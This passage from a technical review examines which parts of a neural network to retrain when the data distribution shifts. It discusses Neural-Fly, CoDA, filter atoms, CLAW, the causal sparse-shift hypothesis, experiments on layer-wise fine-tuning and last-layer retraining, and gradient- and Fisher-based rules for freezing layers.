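The last three columns lie outside the training range. Neural-Fly remained the most accurate there, but its advantage over INDI shrank from 37% lower error at 4.2 metres per second to 14% lower at 12.1, about twice the highest training speed. A growing d would produce this pattern. Changing the vehicle mattered less, with errors 8% to 19% higher when the features were learned on a smaller drone, 52 centimetres wide instead of 85.

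O'Connell and colleagues also prove that a product φ(x)a(wind) can approximate any sufficiently smooth force as closely as desired. The number of coefficients it needs grows like (log 1/δ)ᵐ, where δ is the permitted error and m is the number of variables that describe the wind. The support for using four features comes from the flights, not from the theorem.

In *Hierarchical Meta-learning-based Adaptive Controller*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2023) later found conditions that Neural-Fly could not handle. They flew 41-gram drones in front of three household fans, with a plate attached to each drone to disturb the airflow. They trained on one minute of flight in each of three conditions and tested in a fourth. When they swapped the plate for another kind, Neural-Fly followed a figure-eight path but crashed on a wave-shaped one.

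Xie and colleagues attribute Neural-Fly's difficulties to disturbances that vary within a single training condition, such as unsteady air from a fan. Neural-Fly fits one set of coefficients to each condition, so φ can absorb these variations. Their controller adds a second set of features, with coefficients fitted to short stretches of flight. It completed the path on which Neural-Fly crashed, and its errors in the other three tests were 21% to 29% lower. They report one figure per test and no measure of spread, so the crash is evidence that such failures happen, but weak evidence of how often.

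### CoDA

Neural-Fly adapts only the last stage of the calculation. CoDA, the context-vector method of Kirchmeyer and colleagues, can change weights in every layer. Training chooses the base weights θ₀, the matrix M and a context vector wₑ for each environment e to minimise

Σₑ [ L(θ₀ + Mwₑ, Dₑ) + λ‖Mwₑ‖² ],

where Dₑ is the data from environment e. For a new environment, gradient descent adjusts only w, with the same penalty.

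The penalty is the locality condition, which keeps the weights for every environment close to θ₀. Near θ₀, the loss is approximately quadratic in w. If g and H are the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ₀, the solution is

w = −(MᵀHM + 2λMᵀM)⁻¹ Mᵀg.

The matrix in brackets has to be positive definite for the approximate problem to be convex, although Kirchmeyer and colleagues state that invertibility is enough. A large enough λ makes the matrix positive definite if the columns of M are linearly independent.

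The low-rank condition limits the number of columns of M. Suppose the system's equation is linear in p varying parameters, such as the two rates in a predator–prey model. The gradient of the squared error at θ₀ depends linearly on the true equation, so the gradients for all possible environments lie in a space of about p dimensions, however many weights the network has. The paper gives the limit as p, although the network's own prediction can add one more dimension. The argument covers only the gradient at θ₀, so the best weights for each environment may lie outside this space. In practice, context vectors with p entries gave the lowest errors. Shorter ones could not represent all the variation, and longer ones did slightly worse.

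In the main test, each method received a single trajectory from a new environment. The table shows mean squared prediction errors on other trajectories from that environment. CAVIA also learns a context vector, but this version feeds it to the network alongside the input, which amounts to changing only the first layer's biases.

| System | CoDA | CAVIA | ANIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey (× 10⁻⁵) | 1.24 | 6.26 | 4,570 |
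| Yeast metabolism (× 10⁻⁴) | 1.86 | 2.37 | 1,688 |
| Chemical reaction and diffusion (× 10⁻³) | 0.74 | 1.62 | 3.95 |
| Fluid flow (× 10⁻⁴) | 9.65 | 26.0 | 48.6 |

Adapting only the last layer can work well on the predator–prey system, despite ANIL's huge errors on the first two systems. In another experiment in the paper, Kirchmeyer and colleagues restricted CoDA to the last layer. Its error in the predator–prey training environments was 1.27 × 10⁻⁵, slightly lower than with all layers, while ANIL's was 381 × 10⁻⁵. ANIL took only one gradient step per environment in these tests, which may explain much of the difference.

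For yeast metabolism, where one of the varying parameters enters nonlinearly, the choice of layer did matter. CoDA's error was 28.4 × 10⁻⁴ when adapting the last layer and 2.12 × 10⁻⁴ when adapting the first. Studies also rank the methods differently, since ANIL beat CoDA in most of Blanke and Lelarge's tests.

CoDA needed between four and nine training environments. It had nine for the predator–prey system, with each of the two varying rates set to 0.5, 0.75 or 1.0. Three of the four new environments in the main test lay slightly outside the square spanned by these rates, with at least one rate at 1.125. Kirchmeyer and colleagues then tested 2,601 environments with rates from 0.25 to 1.25. The prediction error was very low inside the square, stayed low just outside it and rose further away. They also estimated the true rates from the context vectors, with an average error of 0.15% inside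 the square and 0.73% outside.

In the main test, using ten target trajectories instead of one lowered CoDA's error only from 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.20 × 10⁻⁵. A single trajectory was therefore nearly enough to determine w, and most of the remaining error must come from the shared part or from the restriction to two context entries.

### Filter atoms

In image networks, the domain-specific part can be a set of small spatial patterns. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *A Dictionary Approach to Domain-Invariant Learning in Deep Networks*, write every filter of a convolutional layer as a weighted sum of a few such patterns, called atoms:

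filter = a₁ψ₁ + a₂ψ₂ + … + a_Kψ_K.

Each domain has its own atoms ψₖ, while all domains share the coefficients aₖ. The atoms process each input channel separately, and the coefficients then combine the channels. Replacing the atoms can therefore adjust for a change in local appearance, such as a rotation or a reversal of light and dark, without altering how the network combines patterns into objects.

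With six atoms of 3 × 3 pixels, a layer needs 54 parameters per domain, however many channels it has. VGG-16, a standard image network, has 13 convolutional layers, so each additional domain adds 702 parameters. Giving each domain its own copy of the convolutional filters would add 14.71 million.

The paper's theorem describes shifts that new atoms can undo. It assumes that two convolutional networks with L layers generate the source and target images from the same hidden representation h. The filters of the two generators may differ only by a smooth spatial distortion in each layer, of size at most ε, with ε below 1/5. The distortion must be odd, meaning that opposite points move in opposite directions. The theorem also requires activation functions that do not amplify differences, filters whose absolute values sum to at most one, and filter sizes that match between the generators and the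 recognition network. Under these conditions, there are target atoms for which the features of a target image differ from those of the matching source image by at most

4ε [ (Σₗ rₗ) ‖∇h‖₁ + 2L‖h‖₁ ],

where rₗ is the filter radius in layer l. The second term vanishes for rigid motions such as small rotations.

The bound is informative for other distortions only when they are slight, because the assumptions already limit the difference between the two sets of features to about 2‖h‖₁. With 13 layers, the second term alone exceeds this limit once ε passes about 0.02. The theorem also does not establish whether training finds the right atoms or how much data it needs.

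Wang and colleagues therefore compared three designs. One network shared all its filters across domains, another had separate filters for each domain in its branched layers, and the third had separate atoms. They trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and a small labelled share of SVHN (photographed house numbers). The table gives accuracy on SVHN in percent.

| Share of SVHN labels used | All filters shared | Separate filters | Separate atoms |
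|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.6 | 81.4 | 85.6 |
| 5% | 80.2 | 78.4 | 82.2 |
| 0.5% (366 images) | 61.0 | 49.6 | 64.4 |

Separate filters did worst with 366 images, as one would expect when fitting many parameters to a small sample. But separate atoms beat fully shared filters at every sample size, so having some domain-specific parameters helped.

In a second experiment, the networks were trained to recognise 725 people from visible-light and infrared photographs. During training, they always received one image of each kind and averaged the features, but in some tests they received only one image. With infrared images alone, accuracy was 52.7% for shared filters, 87.5% for separate filters and 95.0% for separate atoms. With both images, accuracy was above 98% for all three designs.

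In both experiments, data from the target domain helped determine the shared coefficients as well as that domain's own atoms. Two domains were enough to learn both, but the results do not show how well frozen coefficients would suit a third domain, including one outside the training range, if only new atoms were trained.

### CLAW

The designs so far find the small part by least squares or gradient descent. Palafox and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce it directly. Their method, CLAW, adapts a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of a robot's actions so that a planner can choose among them. The world model's base weights and the hypernetwork are shared, and the adapted part is a low-rank update to every layer.

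In a simulated environment, the robot takes random actions for three episodes, or 7.5 to 75 seconds. The hypernetwork converts each step (state, action, reward and next state) into a vector, averages the vectors and generates the low-rank matrices from the result. Adaptation therefore needs no gradient steps. During training, CLAW repeats this procedure in many environments and trains the base weights and the hypernetwork together. It also penalizes large updates, much like CoDA's locality condition.

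The environments came in families of two to twenty, such as walking robots with different actuator strengths. CLAW performed almost as well as a model that was given the true value of the varying property as an extra input. Training low-rank updates by gradient descent on the same three episodes worked less well, and performance collapsed as the number of steps grew. Even the model that was given the true value got worse, which suggests that the extra steps were fitting noise.

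CLAW's generated updates were not always small. In a family of two robots with different bodies, rank-1 updates contained 1,200 numbers and gave an average reward of 548. Scaling and shifting the features used 1,280 numbers and gave 714, which CLAW needed rank 4 to match. At rank 32, CLAW reached 917, but its updates contained 38,400 numbers, 72% of the size of that world model. CLAW's advantage over simpler ways of using the context also disappeared in the largest models tested, which could represent both robots without it.

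Palafox and Fridovich-Keil state that CLAW learns to generate updates only for environments it was trained on, and they tested it on those same environments. Their results therefore show that it can recognise a known environment from a few seconds of data and configure the model accordingly, but not how it handles actuator strengths between the training values or outside their range.

They also compared joint training with adding a hypernetwork to a finished model. They trained a world model on one robot, froze it, and then trained a hypernetwork to adapt it to a second robot. CLAW, which trains both parts together, did better on the second robot with the same total number of training steps and the same amount of data from that robot. This supports training on several domains from the start, but CLAW's base weights differed from the frozen model's in two ways. They were trained on both robots,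 and they were trained together with the hypernetwork. Freezing a base model trained on both robots and then adding the hypernetwork would separate the two effects.

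## The causal argument that most shifts are local

Research on causality gives a reason, based on how the data arise, to expect that the next domain will differ from the earlier ones in only a few respects. Training on several domains does not provide such a reason.

### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

A causal model specifies, for each variable, which other variables directly cause it. These are its parents. If no unobserved variable affects several of the observed ones, the joint distribution factors as

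P(X₁, …, X_d) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) · … · P(X_d | parents of X_d).

Each factor is a causal mechanism. According to the principle of independent causal mechanisms, a change in one mechanism neither alters the others nor carries information about them. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, as formulated in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), adds that small changes in distribution usually do not affect all the factors at once. If so, a model with one module per mechanism could keep most of its modules frozen.

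The hypothesis does not follow from the principle. A new hospital may have different patients, scanners and doctors, so three mechanisms change even though none of the changes caused the others. The formal version can also be weak. In *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) require only that at least one mechanism changes and at least one stays the same, so with 20 variables, a shift that alters 19 mechanisms would count as sparse. They also point out that changes accumulate. Any two domains may differ in few mechanisms even if nearly all the mechanisms vary somewhere in a large collection of domains. A part of the network that can stay frozen for one new domain may therefore have to change for the next.

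### A worked example

*A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of rain and umbrellas. Let A = 1 if it is raining and B = 1 if a passer-by has an open umbrella. Rain causes people to open umbrellas, but opening an umbrella does not cause rain. We can write the joint distribution as P(A)P(B|A), which follows the causal direction, or as P(B)P(A|B), which reverses it. The table gives invented probabilities for a source domain and two target domains. One target domain has a wetter climate, and in the other, 10% of people have an open umbrella whatever the weather.

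| | Source | Wetter climate | New habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal factorisation** | | | |
| P(A=1) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| P(B=1 \| A=1) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| P(B=1 \| A=0) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Reverse factorisation** | | | |
| P(B=1) | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| P(A=1 \| B=1) | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| P(A=1 \| B=0) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In the wetter climate, P(A=1) rises from 0.2 to 0.5, which changes one number in the causal factorisation but three in the reverse factorisation. P(B=1) rises from 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50. By Bayes' rule, P(A=1|B=1) rises from 0.18/0.26 = 0.69 to 0.45/0.50 = 0.90, and P(A=1|B=0) rises from 0.02/0.74 = 0.03 to 0.05/0.50 = 0.10.

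Perry and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If A causes B and either P(A) or P(B|A) changes, then both P(B) and P(A|B) change. The proof assumes faithfulness, which rules out exact cancellations. For example, P(B=1) in the source climate would stay at 0.26 if P(B=1|A=1) fell from 0.9 to 0.5 while P(B=1|A=0) rose from 0.1 to 0.2.

When only one mechanism changes, comparing domains therefore reveals the causal direction, which would take further assumptions to identify from a single domain. In *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for collections of domains in which only P(A) or only P(B|A) varies.

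### Adaptation speed and causal direction

Bengio and colleagues proposed using adaptation speed to find the causal direction. In their experiment, A caused B and each variable had K = 10 possible values. They fitted a causal model and a reverse model to plentiful source data, where both do equally well. They then replaced P(A) with a new random distribution and updated both models by one gradient step per target example. Over 10,000 runs, the causal model typically improved faster on held-out target data. The gap was largest within the first 10 to 20 examples, and both models eventually reached the same level.

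Their explanation is that a module's expected gradient on target data is zero if the module has the right parents and has correctly learned a mechanism that has not changed. In the umbrella example, each rainy day with an umbrella raises the log-odds of P(B=1|A=1) in proportion to 0.1, and each rainy day without one lowers them in proportion to 0.9. Rainy days with an umbrella are nine times as common as those without, so the changes cancel on average. They do not cancel exactly in a small sample, which is a reason to freeze the module.

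Bengio and colleagues then count the parameters each model has to relearn. The causal model has to relearn only P(A), which has K − 1 = 9 free parameters, while the reverse model has to relearn all K² − 1 = 99. They argue that the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to this count.

Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found this argument incomplete, because guarantees for stochastic gradient descent typically do not depend on the number of parameters to update. After T steps, the expected excess loss of the averaged parameters is at most

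( ‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/c + cG² ) / (2√T),

where θ₀ are the source parameters, θ* is the nearest target optimum, c sets the learning rate and G limits the size of the gradients. Since G is the same for both models, the difference between them comes mainly from the distance ‖θ₀ − θ*‖.

When P(A) changes, Bayes' rule adds the same correction to the log-probabilities in each of the K rows of P(A|B), apart from normalisation. The reverse model must therefore repeat the causal model's change in every row and also update P(B), so the squared distance between its old and new parameters is at least K times the causal model's. In the wetter climate, with log-probabilities centred on zero as parameters, the squared distance is 0.96 for the causal model and 2.47 for the reverse model.

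A change in P(B|A) can favour the reverse model. Le Priol and colleagues studied changes that make B independent of A, as the new habits do in the table. The causal model then changes only one number, from 0.90 to 0.10, for a squared distance of 9.66. The reverse model changes three numbers by smaller amounts, for a total squared distance of 5.49. In this example, the causal model has the smaller distance only if the new share of people with umbrellas is between about 39% and 93%.

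Their simulations with 20 values per variable confirmed that models starting closer to the optimum generally adapted faster. When they drew the source probabilities uniformly, the causal model adapted faster after changes to the cause and the reverse model adapted faster after changes to the effect. The causal model was still faster on a balanced average of the two. With sparser probability tables, it was slightly faster after changes to the cause but not consistently faster after changes to the effect.

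Because the same correction to P(A|B) repeats across values of B, a predictor working against the causal direction may also need only a small update. The wetter climate multiplies the odds of rain by four, whether or not an umbrella is in view. A network that predicts rain from umbrellas and outputs log-odds can correct both predictions by adding log 4 to its last offset. The reverse model in these experiments had to relearn every row because it stored each one separately. The number of parameters a shift affects therefore depends on the parameterisation as well as the causal process.

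### Models with separate modules

*On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to systems of 10 and 20 variables. Every model had one small network, or module, for each variable, and the models differed in which inputs a module received. In the causal model, a module received only its variable's direct causes. In other structured models, it received the variable's direct effects, or both causes and effects. In what the paper calls monolithic models, it received all the other variables. Each shift replaced one variable's mechanism with a uniform random choice of its value.

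The structured models adapted much faster than the monolithic ones, but the causal model was only slightly faster than the other structured models, so most of the speedup seems to come from limiting the inputs. Using only causes as inputs mattered more for reliability before adaptation than for speed. Models that used effects as inputs could fail badly when the shift altered one of those effects. For example, a model that predicts rain from open umbrellas would fail if people started opening them regardless of the weather.

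Scherrer and colleagues also let all the modules change and measured their gradients. Many modules in the monolithic models received large updates although their mechanisms had not changed, while the causal model's updates were smaller and concentrated in the module for the altered variable. Training only that module made adaptation faster when there were few target examples, but with enough source and target data, training every module gave nearly the same result. The researchers gave the models the relevant variables and altered exactly one mechanism at a time, so the results are not evidence of how common sparse shifts are.

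Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, calculate what happens when only some mechanisms carry over. Suppose a prediction requires m mechanisms, r of which match mechanisms in the source, and the learner knows which ones match. With N source examples and n target examples, the excess error is at most of order

r/N + (m − r)/n,

leaving out factors for the size of the probability tables and the smallest probabilities. Even one unmatched mechanism leaves a term that only target data can reduce. A mechanism can match even if its inputs change. In one of their examples, the label is X₁ − X₂ (modulo 10, plus noise) in the source and X₃ − X₂ in the target, so the learner can reuse the subtraction module with a different input.

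If the learner does not know which mechanisms match, it has to search for them. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim tested this on the task of finding the greatest common divisor of two digits. The source contained operations such as minimum, maximum and remainder, but not greatest common divisor. With about 20 target examples that recorded the intermediate steps, an exhaustive search did as well as a model given the correct structure. A model trained only on target data was still worse after 1,000 examples. With that many examples, a neural version trained by gradient descent performed about halfway between the exhaustive search and the target-only model.

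*SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) builds the causal structure into a transformer that predicts how objects move. Training penalises connections between objects and gives each source domain its own vector, which can affect the predictions for selected objects. To adapt the model to a new domain, Lei and colleagues retrained only this vector, using five recorded trajectories. The model had lower errors than a fine-tuned standard transformer, including on new combinations of known changes. It also beat a model with a fixed causal graph, similar to AdaRL. They acknowledge that there may be no vector that can express entirely new behaviour, such as a ball that teleports. The model could learn such behaviour if more of the network were fine-tuned on enough data.

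Another approach adds modules as new shifts occur. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) keeps a robot's original controller and adds small expert modules that correct its actions. This was more stable than retraining the whole system. It improved performance under shifts that caused consistent failures and did not harm performance in the original conditions.

### From mechanisms to weights

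These models have a place for each change because their designers provided one. A network trained only to predict need not have such a place, even if it fits the source perfectly. Take the function y = |x|, which Lehman and Stanley (2026) use in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. With φ as the ReLU function, a network can compute it as

k(φ(x) + φ(−x)), with k = 1, or as aφ(x) + bφ(−x), with a = b = 1.

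The two networks produce identical outputs. Suppose the slope doubles in the target domain and every target example has x > 0. Retraining k gives the correct function, 2|x|, everywhere. Retraining a and b gives a = 2 but leaves b at 1, so the predictions for negative x are wrong. The single change in the process requires changing one weight in the first network, but two weights together in the second.

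*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to produce networks of the second kind, which store one concept in several places and entangle it with others. Lehman and Stanley tested how this affects adaptation by comparing well-organised networks with gradient-trained networks that had nearly the same outputs. The well-organised networks were either built by hand to compute |x| or bred by users of Picbreeder, a website for evolving images. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly fine-tuned each network towards a variation and back on part of its inputs, then measured the error on the other inputs.

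The organised networks forgot much less, but even the hand-built ones lost their symmetry when the new slope was too far from the old one. Training new networks to copy the organised representations also reduced forgetting, but this requires already having an organised network.

Two networks can also learn the same algorithm and spread it over different numbers of neurons. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add numbers modulo 31. With the common optimiser Adam, the first layer used the equivalent of 154 of its 256 neurons. When they equalised the size of the gradients across neurons, the layer used the equivalent of 254. Test accuracy was 99.8% in the first case and 97.6% in the second.

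The more concentrated networks adapted about twice as fast to subtraction, largely by using neurons that were nearly unused for addition. Since a − b = a + (−b), reordering the first-layer weights for the second number would have been enough to switch from addition to subtraction. The use of spare neurons suggests that training found a less direct solution.

In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) tested whether knowing where a change takes effect helps in choosing what to retrain. Asiaee fine-tuned all of Pythia-410M, a small open language model, separately on three sets of questions, then copied the activations of selected components from each fine-tuned model into the original. The test measured how much of the improvement in the probability of the reference answers this recovered. Copying the activations of five of the 408 components recovered 93% of the improvement on MMLU (general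 knowledge) and all of it on PubMedQA (biomedical questions), but only 34% on GSM8K.

Asiaee then trained low-rank updates with equal numbers of parameters on different sets of layers. The table gives the average loss on test answers, where lower is better.

| Layers trained | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by copying activations | 1.310 | 0.727 | 1.178 |
| Chosen at random | 1.278 | 0.730 | 1.192 |
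| All layers, at lower rank | 1.227 | 0.727 | 1.296 |

On GSM8K, training the chosen layers worked less well than training random ones, and training all the layers worked best. On the other two datasets, the chosen layers beat random ones by less than the variation between runs. Copying inserts the fine-tuned activations directly, but an update has to learn to produce them, which a small update may be unable to do.

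The test has two weaknesses. Predicting the end of the answer accounted for 89% of the improvement on MMLU and about 60% on PubMedQA, so the few important components may mostly reflect a change in answer format. Asiaee also chose layers using only their attention heads' scores, although three to five of the top five components in the full ranking were feed-forward blocks. Choosing layers by the full ranking would be a fairer test.

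## Which layers to retrain for which shift

The layers Asiaee chose did little better than random ones, but in image classifiers the choice can matter a great deal. Lee and colleagues tested this by retraining one part of a network at a time under seven shifts, which they sorted into input, feature and label shifts.

### The best part for each type of shift

The input shifts are image corruptions such as blur, frost and noise, always at the highest severity, with 14 types in CIFAR-10-C and 15 in ImageNet-C. The feature shifts, Living-17 and Entity-30, change the subclasses within each class. CIFAR-Flip is a pure label shift that renumbers each class y as 9 − y. The other two label shifts break a spurious correlation between the label and another attribute. In Waterbirds, the label is land bird or water bird and the attribute is the background. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the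 label is blond or not blond and the attribute is gender. The target samples for both contain equal numbers of every combination of label and attribute.

These samples were small: 1,000 images for CIFAR-10-C, five per class for ImageNet-C, 50 per class for Living-17 and Entity-30, and 100 per combination for Waterbirds and CelebA. The two CIFAR tasks used a ResNet-26, which has three blocks of convolutional layers and a last layer. The others used a ResNet-50 with four blocks, pretrained on ImageNet. For each method, Lee and colleagues chose among three learning rates and decided when to stop training based on accuracy on additional labelled target images. The table gives averages over three runs, in percent.

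| Dataset | Best part to retrain | No adaptation | Best part | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | First block | 52.6 | 82.8 | 79.9 |
| ImageNet-C | First block | 18.2 | 51.6 | 50.7 |
| Living-17 | Middle or later block | 80.7 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| Entity-30 | Middle or later block | 58.6 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-Flip | Last layer | 0 | 93.8 | 85.9 |
| Waterbirds | Last layer | 31.7 | 89.9 | 88.0 |
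| CelebA | Last layer | 27.8 | 86.2 | 82.2 |

The figures for Waterbirds and CelebA are presumably worst-group accuracies, although the paper's table lists them as averages. A network that got only the two majority groups right would already average 50% on a balanced target.

Retraining only the best part of the network beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets, but the lead on Living-17 is smaller than its standard error. The lead is largest on CIFAR-Flip, where reversing the order of the last layer's ten outputs solves the task exactly. A fully fine-tuned network could represent this solution too, but it scored 8 points lower. On CIFAR-10-C, retraining early layers helped even with one target image per class.

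The pattern also appeared in a different kind of network, a vision transformer. On Living-17, retraining the third of its four blocks gave 86.1%, compared with 77.3% for full fine-tuning and 72.6% for retraining only the last layer.

Two other datasets contain natural shifts. Camelyon17 consists of tissue images from different hospitals. FMoW consists of satellite images of 62 types of building or land use, with Africa as the target region. Lee and colleagues retrained parts of a vision transformer on 100 tissue images or 62 satellite images. They first used the optimiser SGD for both source training and adaptation, then repeated the experiment with AdamW, which usually suits such networks better. The last column shows results for a larger transformer.

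| Retrained part | Camelyon17, SGD | Camelyon17, AdamW | FMoW, SGD | FMoW, AdamW | FMoW, AdamW, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 96.2 | 35.5 | 41.7 | 50.3 |
| Embedding (first) layer | 95.6 | 96.9 | 36.0 | 41.8 | 50.1 |
| First three blocks | 92.5 | 95.0 | 39.8 | 26.7 | 51.6 |
| Last three blocks | 87.5 | 96.6 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 52.4 |
| Last layer | 90.1 | 96.7 | 36.9 | 42.6 | 52.3 |
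| Everything | 92.3 | 96.4 | 38.9 | 29.2 | 52.9 |

The SGD results fit the earlier view that the tissue images are close to the input shifts and the satellite images are close to the feature shifts. However, the AdamW model for Camelyon17 was more accurate before adaptation than any SGD model was after it, and the choice of layers changed its accuracy by less than 2 points. On FMoW, the choice still mattered for the smaller network, where full fine-tuning did much worse than no adaptation, but for the larger network full fine-tuning was slightly ahead. Better source training and a larger network can remove most of the benefit of choosing the right layers.

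### Damaging one part on purpose

With natural shifts, nobody knows for certain which part of the network needs to change, so Lee and colleagues created shifts with a known location by adding noise to the weights of one part of the CIFAR-10 network. They then retrained each part in turn. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Retrained part | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in last layer |
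|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Second block | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Third block | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
| Everything | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

Retraining the damaged part worked best, except that retraining the third block fully compensated for a damaged last layer. When the first block was damaged, retraining a later part recovered less the further that part was from the first block. This makes sense if the damage destroys information that later layers cannot restore.

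Retraining the right part gained at most 4.7 points over full fine-tuning, while retraining the wrong part could lose more than 60. In this test, retraining one part can always solve the problem, because restoring that part's original weights would do so. Under a natural shift, retraining a single part may not be enough.

### Last-layer retraining against spurious correlations

Last-layer retraining works on Waterbirds because the frozen layers already recognise the birds. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) showed this by testing networks on ordinary photographs and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The networks started from ImageNet weights and trained on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

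| Background matches bird in training | Ordinary test images | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background could tell the birds apart once the background was removed. Its features were adequate, but its last layer gave the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues correct this with deep feature reweighting, which discards the last layer and fits a new one by logistic regression. They fit it on a small dataset in which every combination of label and background is equally common, so the background no longer helps to predict the label.

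To find where this stops working, they built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. The bottom half determined the correct label, and the top digit agreed with that label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images. At 100%, the networks, which did not start from ImageNet weights, relied entirely on the top digit and got every image in the worst group wrong. Training a new last layer still gave high accuracy when the bottom half showed a 7 or 9, or a coat or dress, but not when it showed a car or truck. When the top digit disagreed with the label in 1% or 5% of training images, a new last layer came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three tasks.

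A likely reason is that once the network can predict every training label from the digit, almost no error remains to drive the learning of a difficult feature. A few training examples whose label the digit does not predict leave some error to learn from. In the car-and-truck case, the error stays high as long as the features are frozen, as in the earlier example where the first layer had discarded a coordinate.

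The composition of the retraining data matters as much as the features. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets that retraining the last layer gave large improvements when the groups were better balanced than in the training set, and none when the balance was the same. Some earlier studies had reported gains even with the same imbalance. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues first suspected that fresh data led gradient descent to a more robust classifier, but their experiments did not support this. They also found that two methods that seemed to work without group labels indirectly improve the balance. One of them gives more weight to examples that the original network gets wrong, which come disproportionately from the minority groups.

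### Automatic selection rules

If the type of shift is unknown, one can retrain each part separately and keep the version that does best on held-out target data. Lee and colleagues used this cross-validation method to get the "best part" figures in the first table. It needs one training run per part and enough labelled target data to compare the retrained versions. Lee and colleagues also tested two rules that need only one run and score each tensor (a layer's weight matrix or its offsets) from its gradient g.

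The first rule uses the relative gradient norm,

RGN = ‖g‖ / ‖θ‖,

where θ is the tensor's current value. A large ratio means that the target loss is sensitive to changes that are small relative to the existing weights. At every epoch, the rule rescales the ratios to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies each tensor's learning rate by the result, so most layers slow down instead of freezing.

When noise had damaged one part of the network, this rule gave that part the highest learning rates and reached 92.0% to 92.8% accuracy, about the same as retraining only that part. The rule was much less effective on the seven datasets, where it beat full fine-tuning by an average of 0.8 points, compared with 2.8 points for retraining only the best part. It gained nothing on Waterbirds or CelebA.

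The second rule uses a signal-to-noise ratio. With gᵢⱼ as entry j of the gradient on input i, the paper defines it as

SNR = averageᵢ [ (meanⱼ gᵢⱼ)² / varianceⱼ gᵢⱼ ].

The rule freezes tensors whose rescaled ratio is below a threshold. On CIFAR-Flip it reached only 17.3% accuracy, compared with 85.9% for full fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues do not explain this failure, but the formula suggests a cause. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient of the last layer's weights on one input is (p − y)zᵀ, where p holds the predicted probabilities, y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and z holds the features. The entries of p − y always sum to zero, so the mean over j is zero and the rule freezes the last layer on every dataset, including CIFAR-Flip, where only the last layer needs to change.

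The text describes the ratio as a comparison across inputs, so the code may differ from the formula. Even if it does, the last layer's gradients would largely cancel on CIFAR-Flip, because about as many images would raise a given class's score as lower it. A threshold of zero would have frozen nothing and matched full fine-tuning, so the threshold search presumably did not include zero.

Another group of rules uses Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in the weights alters the predicted probabilities. If p(y|x) is the model's prediction, the Fisher matrix is

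F = E[ ∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ ],

and a small weight change δ moves the predicted distribution by about ½ δᵀFδ, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Rostami, Chen and Hosseini (2026), in *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, start with every weight trainable and track how the distribution of Fisher values within each group of weights changes during training. They freeze a group when its change, averaged over recent checks, falls below μ + λσ. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the change across all groups, and λ sets how readily groups freeze.

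On 19 image classification tasks, this method averaged 61.6%, compared with 60.0% for full fine-tuning, while training about a third as many weights on average. The first and last layers stayed trainable longest. On eight of the tasks, Rostami and colleagues replaced the Fisher signal with other signals.

| Signal for freezing | Average accuracy (%) | Average weights trained (millions) |
|---|---|---|
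| Change in Fisher distribution | 82.7 | 7.0 |
| Size of weight updates | 77.8 | 5.6 |
| Size of Fisher values | 76.0 | 11.6 |
| Size of gradients | 70.7 | 8.1 |
| Random | 63.8 | 4.0 |

The comparison confounds which weights a rule trains with how many it trains. Rostami and colleagues adjusted λ to even out the number of weights trained, but it still varied widely between tasks. The gradient rule trained 13.5 million weights on photographs of house numbers, where it beat the Fisher rule, and only 2.4 million on pet breeds, where it scored 21.7%.

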